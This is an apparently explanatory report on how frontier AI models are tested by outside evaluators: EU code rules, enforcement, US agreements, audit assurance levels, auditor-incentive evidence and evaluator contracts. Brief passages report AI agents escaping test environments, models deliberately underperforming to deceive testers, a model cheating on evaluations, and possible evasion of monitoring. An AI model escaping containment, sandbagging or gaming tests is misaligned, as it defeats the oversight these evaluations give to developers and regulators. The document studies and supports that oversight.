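Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, the first time the company had left the institute out. De Zoete said no organisation outside the United States had access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official called this standing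 policy for every new frontier model. Neither company responded to ITPro, and UK AISI said it continued to work closely with both.

If the reports are accurate, the British institute, which has the strongest public record of cyber findings, can lose its turn to test models before release because of a decision made in another country. Britain has no frontier developer comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic, so it has little to withhold in return.

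### Access by invitation

A voluntary tester sees only what developers choose to show it, and the British episode is one example. In May 2026 the Commission had an AI law and an AI Office but no hands-on access to the leading models. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos Preview without getting as far as discussing access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A spokesperson avoided saying whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access.

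Voluntary cooperation has an advantage that compulsion may not reproduce. During the classifier tests, Anthropic gave the institutes models with different levels of protection, internal documents and live scores from its filters, and was in daily contact with them in critical phases. Anthropic says this sustained contact uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would have. A law can require a company to hand over a model and its records, but it is harder to make engineers share where they think the weak points are. The best arrangement for a government is probably voluntary cooperation with a legal power in reserve, and the EU has come closest to that arrangement.

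### When the EU's code expects an outside evaluator

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations). The drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

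The code is a voluntary way of meeting the duties. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment covering four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer does its own tests, and Appendix 3.5 also requires evaluation by qualified outsiders unless one of two exceptions applies.

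The exception for a "similarly safe or safer" model would suit, for example, a smaller version of a model that a company has already assessed. The developer has to meet three conditions when it compares the new model with a "safe reference model":

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of ability relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
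- It knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A flagship model that clearly beats its predecessor should fail the benchmark condition and need an outside evaluation. But a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as the reference even if it never went through the code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows that model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore use the exception to avoid outside evaluation of a new model by comparing it with an older one that outsiders had never evaluated either.

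The other exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The developer has to start the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If nobody suitable takes the job, the developer may proceed, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible because there are so few evaluators. It could also help a company whose terms are so unattractive that good evaluators decline, though the company would have to give the AI Office a justification for using the exception.

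### Who qualifies, and what counts as a rigorous test

The code defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free of the developer's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect this independence. It needs expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and it must agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees.

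This definition does not limit the role to private firms, so a government institute could qualify. It also does not ban payment. It rules out financial dependence but does not specify how much of its income an evaluator could earn from one developer.

Outside tests have to meet the same scientific standard as the developer's own, and the code divides that standard into three requirements.

| Requirement | What it means | Examples of evidence |
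|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible for the test in question | Large enough samples; repeated runs under different conditions; precautions against test questions entering the training data; close reading of transcripts |
| External validity | The result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test environment differs from real conditions; a variety of environments |
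| Reproducibility | Other people get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions | Independent reproduction; peer review; secure release of data and code to the AI Office |

Suppose an evaluator runs a hacking test hundreds of times on a simulated network with no defenders and gets a stable success rate. The result could be accurate and reproducible but still be a poor guide to attacks on a bank with a good security team.

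The code also sets a minimum for elicitation. Testers must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must give it tools like those it will have in normal use. They should minimise the chance that the model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose. Testers need suitable access and time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

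### What happens to the results

The developer includes any available outside reports in a Model Report for the AI Office, subject to confidentiality duties. It must explain why it chose the evaluator, and whether and how the evaluator's input affected its decision to go ahead. The evaluator controls publication of its findings. The public may see only a summary of the Model Report, from which the developer can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards if published.

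The developer may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, using criteria it has written and justified itself. An outside evaluator can make a bad decision harder to defend, but it has no veto. The AI Office also has no routine chance to object before release, because the Model Report isn't due until the model goes on the market. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late.

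Outside testing continues after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

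### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a company for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

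The Commission first used these powers on 29 August. It sent formal requests about safety and security to developers it did not publicly name, asking about independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent other formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

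Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has described using outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act, though the code allows two exceptions. She also said that on 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments. It asked how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

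Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of the two companies to begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. An investigation would be legally difficult because the Act exempts some research activity and the escapes happened during testing, though Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment. An investigation would also be politically difficult because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

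### American agreements and the White House Accord

Testing in the United States still depends on developers' consent. In May 2026 the institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones, which it had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. In August the administration finalised a set of voluntary cyber tests. A developer that took part in all of this testing could still release a model after a worrying result.

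Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord deals with the companies' own controls. Its name follows Trump's order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which also changed CAISI's name to CAISSI.

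Under the accord, each company is to keep an internal team that monitors its models, commission independent external assessments and set up an independent board committee. The committee receives the audit reports and makes sure the company corrects any shortcomings, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The accord is voluntary and "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would break a public promise but no law. The promise may still have some force, because a board that has received a critical audit report will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problems.

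Firmer rules were still proposals in late 2026. In July two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to review the risks and the federal response. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, it had 120 days to make recommendations, which put its deadline in early 2027.

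On 30 November Amodei suggested a larger role for CAISSI, writing that new legislation could empower it to determine when developers should pause training (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That would turn a small institute that tests by agreement into a body able to halt some of the industry's most expensive projects. It would need many more staff, and who directs it would matter much more than it does now.

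Illinois has chosen yearly outside audits under SB 315 instead of a testing institute of its own, though the developer still hires the auditor.

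## The case that testing commissioned by developers is not assurance

The developer usually chooses who evaluates a model before release, sets the length of the test and can choose not to invite the same evaluator back. Critics draw different conclusions from this. Gabriel Alfour, who campaigns on extinction risk from AI, thinks outside evaluations help the companies they examine and should get no more funding. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues say outside testing is valuable but lacks features that people take for granted when an accountant or aviation inspector signs a report.

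### The charge that evaluations help the companies

Alfour co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and advises ControlAI, an AI policy non-profit, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He attacked evaluations in an essay aimed mainly at METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI. In a separate essay, *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) complained that most AI policy groups worry about looking respectable while most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction.

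Alfour starts with a document in which Apollo explained how its work would reduce risk. Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and action when an evaluation produced worrying results. Alfour replies that no such regulations exist, so a worrying result has no consequences. He knows of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked, delayed or restricted. He also thinks evaluations have drawn attention and resources away from campaigns for such regulations.

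Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Alfour therefore argues that the burden of proof should be on developers, who should have to prove that their research will not kill everyone before they continue it. Pre-release testing puts the burden on outsiders instead, because the company goes ahead unless one of them shows that a particular model is dangerous. The tests also cannot supply the proof he wants. UK AISI says its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

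Finally, Alfour denies that the evaluators are independent. Companies decide who gets access, when, and under what non-disclosure terms, and he says insiders told him they would lose access if they criticised a company in public. He quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said its work so far had not provided meaningful oversight, partly because METR had no formal permission to alert anyone. Staff also move between companies and evaluators. METR's chief executive came from DeepMind and OpenAI, and UK AISI's chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team. Alfour fears that the public takes these organisations' silence about extinction as a neutral sign that the situation is not urgent. If he is right on all these points, evaluators give companies free testing and good publicity and get very little in return.

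### How the evaluators can reply

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has made the best-known case for the other side. A company may take a risk because it expects a rival to take it anyway. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, she argued that concrete tests can ease this pressure, because companies can agree in advance that a given result will trigger a given safety measure. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, described in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* how developers' safety policies now work this way, with red lines that call for stronger security once a model reaches a certain ability.

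On this view, the tests have to come before the law, because legislators can't set a threshold for an ability nobody knows how to measure. Some readers of Alfour's essay replied similarly, and added that a law is easier to pass when the organisations that would carry it out already exist.

His claim about regulation is now partly out of date. The EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluation of most new flagship models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to reduce a risk. But the code still leaves the release decision to the developer, so Apollo's second assumption holds only in part. Evaluations have also had some effect on what companies release. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after the British and American institutes broke them, and Brundage and colleagues cite other problems the two institutes found that developers fixed before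 release. But Alfour is looking for effects such as a halted release, and none of these evaluations led to one.

The burden-of-proof argument is harder to answer. A red line shifts some of the burden to developers, because one whose model crosses it has to show that its protections are good enough. Below the line, release is still the default, and a weak test can wrongly place a dangerous model there. But ending evaluations would not create the rule Alfour wants, and a government that did demand proof of safety would need someone outside the company to check it. He also offers no evidence that the money and staff would otherwise have gone into campaigning, so his argument supports the claim that evaluations are insufficient much better than the claim that they do harm.

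His point about access is the strongest, and people in the field largely concede it. Brundage and colleagues write that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. Brundage's co-authors include Painter, two of his METR colleagues, and staff of Apollo and the evaluator Transluce, though not every author endorses every claim. METR has published unwelcome results, including its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for METR to measure it properly. Dependence on access clearly doesn't silence evaluators altogether, but outsiders can't tell how much they soften or leave out.

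### What would count as an audit

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying means confirming something specific, such as how much computing power a training run used, while evaluating means measuring or describing a property, such as how well a model writes attack code. Pre-release testing is mostly evaluation, and developers' claims are often too vague to verify.

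The audit would cover the whole company, because an accurate test of one model can give a false picture of the risk. A developer may control its flagship product well while running a riskier research model internally. It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. UK AISI had a version of this problem with GPT-5.5, when it could not check OpenAI's fix on the final configuration. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that chains many tools. A company with a secure public product may also guard its model weights badly, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards.

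Older industries have dealt with similar problems, usually after a disaster. Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, so readers know how much checking supports an opinion. Audit rules commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Frontier AI has no equivalent board, no agreed audit criteria and only the beginnings of standard contract terms. Brundage and colleagues do not treat the older industries as gold standards, since Enron had an auditor and Boeing's 737 MAX crashed after regulators had let the company certify too much of its own work.

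### The four AI Assurance Levels

To show how much confidence an audit can justify, they propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Access | Time | What a relying party may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the company's decisions about it | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; chain of thought; written statements and interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system, if the company's statements are true |
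| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice | Partial access to model internals; safety documents, logs and incident records; interviews across departments | Months at least | The company did what it claimed in the areas the auditor sampled, unless it set out to deceive |
| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision | Full access to models and training data; relevant internal messages; all relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Several years | The finding is very likely true, though a sophisticated deception could survive |
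| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus the hardware and the monitoring tools | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent audit teams | Continuous | The finding holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat, unless it has a completely new method |

The biggest practical change comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests on the model but largely accepts the company's account of everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor also reruns a sample of the company's internal tests, compares written policy with what staff say happened, and checks that the model on sale is the one it examined. It could then report, for example, that the company had followed its own release procedure. These checks would catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a hidden training run.

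An AAL-3 certificate would lapse automatically after a material change, and someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. AAL-4 is for situations with almost no trust, such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping an AI safety agreement.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They want AAL-1 to be the minimum for every frontier developer and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

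Several of the authors work for organisations that would gain business from more auditing, including the testing company UL Solutions, so some caution is appropriate. The levels also measure how closely an auditor looks, not how demanding the standard is. An AAL-3 audit against a lax safety policy would give customers great confidence that the company had followed the policy, but not that the policy was adequate.

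### Where a typical pre-release test falls

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first audits to reach it. METR examined Anthropic's method and evidence, including test results, descriptions of the safeguards and information about how the company was using the models.

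METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had roughly AAL-1 access, since METR used an API, read the chain of thought and relied on OpenAI's written answers to its checklist. Irregular's test of the same model probably falls below AAL-1. It measured hacking ability, perhaps better than a broad audit would, but did not examine how OpenAI made its decisions. Most outside evaluators of frontier models get less access than METR or Irregular did, often no more than ordinary users have.

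A typical pre-release test is therefore at AAL-1 or below. A bank that reads the results can conclude that competent people looked for certain dangers for a few weeks and reported what they found, but not that the company follows its own safety policy or that the results will still hold after the next update. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not determine whether later models were learning to evade monitoring. Answering that question would require the logs and internal access of AAL-2 or higher.

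### Who pays the evaluator

Philanthropy and developers generally fund AI assessment. OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators whatever the result, but METR declines payment. Paying regardless of the result removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again may still prefer not to upset the client.

Finance offers some evidence that it matters who pays the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

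The evidence so far is an anecdote and a correlation. The best experimental evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that randomly changed how auditors got their work and pay.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than it would cost to take the measurements, which some auditors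 had evidently not done.

The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
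- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the backchecks showed them to be.

The other plants kept the old system. The researchers also had some of the readings at these plants repeated, but did not use the results to monitor or reward the auditors.

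Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

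Average pollution in the treatment group also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The researchers later took their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie, which funds impact evaluations, helped pay for the trial.

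Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so their experiment did not measure the effect of each one separately. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

### What carries over to AI

The 80% figure doesn't apply to AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors invented numbers, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. If developers do influence evaluators, they are more likely to affect which risks the evaluators test, how the evaluators word their findings and what they leave out.

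The trial still shows that professional rules may not be enough when the client chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat already licensed auditors and limited how long each could serve the same plant, but it received false reports anyway. Illinois will have the same basic arrangement under SB 315.

Random assignment would be hard to copy in frontier AI because it works when one qualified auditor can replace another. The field has perhaps a few hundred full-time specialists, most of them in organisations that concentrate on particular risks. A regulator could choose at random among several cyber evaluators, but METR might be the only candidate for evaluating autonomous capability.

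Backchecks look more promising. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of tests if the developer kept the exact model version available. This would expose careless or dishonest scoring but not a bad test, because repeating a weak attempt to draw out a dangerous ability will produce the same low score. A pollution reading measures a physical quantity and can be compared with a legal limit, while AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure. This also makes it hard to pay evaluators for accuracy, though a fund could pay bonuses for jailbreaks that a second team confirms.

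Central payment would be the easiest part to introduce, but it would not guarantee access. METR takes no money from developers and still needs their permission to see an unreleased model. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, so it could not respond to an honest auditor by refusing entry. Plants also had reason to fear the regulator, and better reports probably reduced pollution only where the authorities were likely to act on them. The trial therefore supports part of Alfour's argument.

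### A pooled assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They base the proposal on the TÜV, the German inspection system. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and the TÜV grew out of it.

Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues suggest, even $10 million would pay for about 16 to 33 AAL-1 audits, so the sums are small for companies of this size. The formula needs work, though. The estimate seems to count all of the companies' capital spending, not only the part for AI. A developer that rents its computers would also contribute much less than one that builds its own data centres, even if their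 models were equally dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie chose this structure partly because pooling money can create antitrust problems for competitors. The fund would also need rules on who qualifies as an assessor and which methods it accepts. Those rules could keep out incompetent assessors, but they could exclude a critic with an unfamiliar method, and they would need constant revision as models changed.

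Pooled funding would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company, but still dependent on the industry. Developers could all prefer lenient evaluators, and they could stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a run of bad reports. A developer that never joined would avoid the cost and the scrutiny.

Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to change companies after a set period so that they do not become too close to one client. This would be difficult with so few specialists, because a company might have to replace an experienced evaluator with a weaker one or with nobody. Rotation would also interrupt the long working relationships that Anthropic credits with uncovering its more complex weaknesses.

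They recognise that funding alone is not enough, and suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments to protect trade secrets, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. The technical measures would help a developer willing to give access but worried about leaks. A reluctant developer could still refuse, and a voluntary fund could do little to pressure it.

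Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers in high-risk sectors and a pool run by a regulator. They don't yet endorse any of these options because there is limited evidence on how well they work. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate results, but some have excluded AI from their policies. A compulsory levy run by a regulator would come closest to the Gujarat system, because a company could not withdraw its money after a bad report. The law that created the levy would also have to give evaluators a right to access the model, or developers would still decide who could test it.

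## The terms on which developers admit outside evaluators

Where no law gives evaluators access, they see an unreleased model only on the developer's terms. A contract sets out what the evaluator can examine and how much of its findings it can share. A customer or regulator reading the published result usually hasn't seen that contract. In November 2025, however, OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with pre-deployment evaluators.

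### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

The confidentiality clause requires an evaluator to keep secret whatever it learns about OpenAI's business, technology and research. The clause also covers the evaluator's own "work product" and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model therefore cannot announce it without permission, and it cannot tell readers the terms it worked under. It may still use information that was already public, that it already had, or that it lawfully received from someone else.

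Ownership of the work varies between evaluators. Some keep the right to use it, and others get that right back from OpenAI under a licence. Either way, they may use it only for non-commercial research, publication, science or education. An evaluator could publish its findings in a paper with OpenAI's approval, but could not sell them to an insurer deciding whether to cover the model.

The publication clause matters most to the public. An evaluator must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The evaluator also needs advance written permission to disclose confidential information, which includes all results from "non-public models". OpenAI defines these as any model, version or snapshot it has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date.

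Suppose an evaluator finds in July that an early checkpoint gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus. OpenAI retrains the model and releases it in August. The July checkpoint is still non-public, so the evaluator needs permission to describe what it found. It could test the released model instead, but the retraining may have removed the problem. The evaluator would also need permission to describe results from helpful-only models, which developers don't normally release. OpenAI can therefore keep the most informative results about a model's underlying abilities private the longest.

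Another excerpt is less restrictive, and its different wording suggests that it comes from a different type of agreement. It lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on the version that OpenAI has released to the public. It also allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, so an evaluator could answer a subpoena, although the evaluator must try to limit any required disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts includes an exception for an evaluator that wants to warn a regulator on its own initiative.

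Reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular have come out after OpenAI's usual review for confidentiality and accuracy. Some of their findings are unflattering, so OpenAI does not use its approval to block all criticism. But the published clause does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval, and readers cannot know how many reports, if any, went unpublished.

OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on the results gives an evaluator no further right to publish.

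### AEF-1 and how SecureBio applies it

Evaluators have written their own terms. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to which SecureBio belongs, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). What counts as sufficient therefore depends on whether the evaluator is testing capability or safeguards.

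SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies each of the five parts. OpenAI's published terms match some parts better than others.

| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice | OpenAI's terms of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests a version close to the one on release, asks for another without filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was insufficient | Models intended for release by default; helpful-only models and internal information when the evaluation needs them |
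| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks developers to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money; discloses which | Offers payment or free model use, never dependent on results |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports | Independent evaluators use their own methods, but OpenAI approves what they publish |
| Transparent methods and results | Reports which tests it ran, on which versions, with what settings and over what period | Results from non-public models stay confidential unless OpenAI permits disclosure |
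| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property, and says whether this materially affects its conclusions | Evaluators must protect OpenAI's information; the excerpts don't require OpenAI to explain what it removes |

The two sets of terms differ most on who controls the final report. SecureBio shows a developer the report before publication so the developer can point out confidential business information. It does not let the developer redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. For example, a developer could ask to remove a description of its filter design, but not a finding that its model helped with nine out of ten dangerous tasks.

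SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It did this for GPT-5.5. If it later finds a mistake or changes its mind, it publishes a correction.

Other rules protect the tests from the developer. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. Much higher scores on the tasks that others had handled would suggest that those tasks had leaked into the model's training. SecureBio also looks for signs that tasks have become public, and marks its evaluations with canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that are easy to search for. Developers receive summary scores without the answers, so they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks. SecureBio's terms also forbid them to train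 on any part of the evaluations.

These are good rules, but SecureBio cannot enforce all of them alone. A developer with a contractual right to approve publication doesn't need to redact an awkward number, because it can refuse to approve the report. SecureBio can publish without permission only where the developer has agreed to that, and the developer can probably find another evaluator that asks for less. Finding one would be harder if more evaluators insisted on AEF-1.

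### How much access is enough

The EU's code of practice tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term vague enough to cover almost anything. Charnock and colleagues try to make it more precise by distinguishing access to the model, information about it, and time for the evaluation.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests to the model and reads its responses. Such access can include the chain of thought and versions of the model that don't refuse requests, so it isn't necessarily shallow. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol would count as black-box, although it included the raw reasoning and a version with reduced safeguards.

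Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model has a 3% chance of beginning a forbidden answer, ten independent samples will miss it about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). An evaluator with log-probabilities could see the 3% chance immediately. White-box access lets the evaluator study all of the model's internal activity and retrain it, as OpenAI itself did when it looked for the worst gpt-oss could do.

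An evaluator that knows how a developer ran its own tests can look for what those tests missed, and one that knows what was in the training data can judge whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. Evaluators often lack time more than anything else. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, far less than the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests for most tests. In so little time, an evaluator can run tests it has already built but can do little to design new ones or investigate an odd result.

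Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three access levels. These describe how much an evaluator can see, unlike the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable | Matching phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
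| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

The matching is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect it to change as practice does. It suggests that the code requires little, since any of the three phrases can satisfy "appropriate". A developer could let evaluators query the model through an API, give them a short description of it, and reasonably call this best practice. The AI Office would have to insist on more for a major release.

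Developers have some reason to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and one that works for several companies may unintentionally pass knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised document rooms, as other industries do. Tools that would let an evaluator analyse a model without seeing its secrets are not yet efficient enough for routine use on large models.

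Evaluators also have to show that they can keep secrets. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its researchers can read transcripts only from models they are authorised to see. METR's *Updates* record that in August 2026 it disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but developers would want to know about such incidents when deciding whether to give it more access.

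### The September pledges

Even a thorough test before release leaves out most of what happens inside a company. Staff may use a powerful model for months before customers do, and METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing was inadequate for this reason. Embedded evaluators are supposed to examine what these tests leave out.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). As the first of three steps, he proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders permanent, employee-like access. The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*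 quotes him as saying that the team could check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts". This would be much closer to an audit than most earlier evaluations.

Anthropic committed on its own to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Both companies also promised evaluators independence in reporting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

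In a public letter the same month, evaluators set out their minimum conditions: control over their findings, broad access to the companies and safety from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

### The dispute over publication

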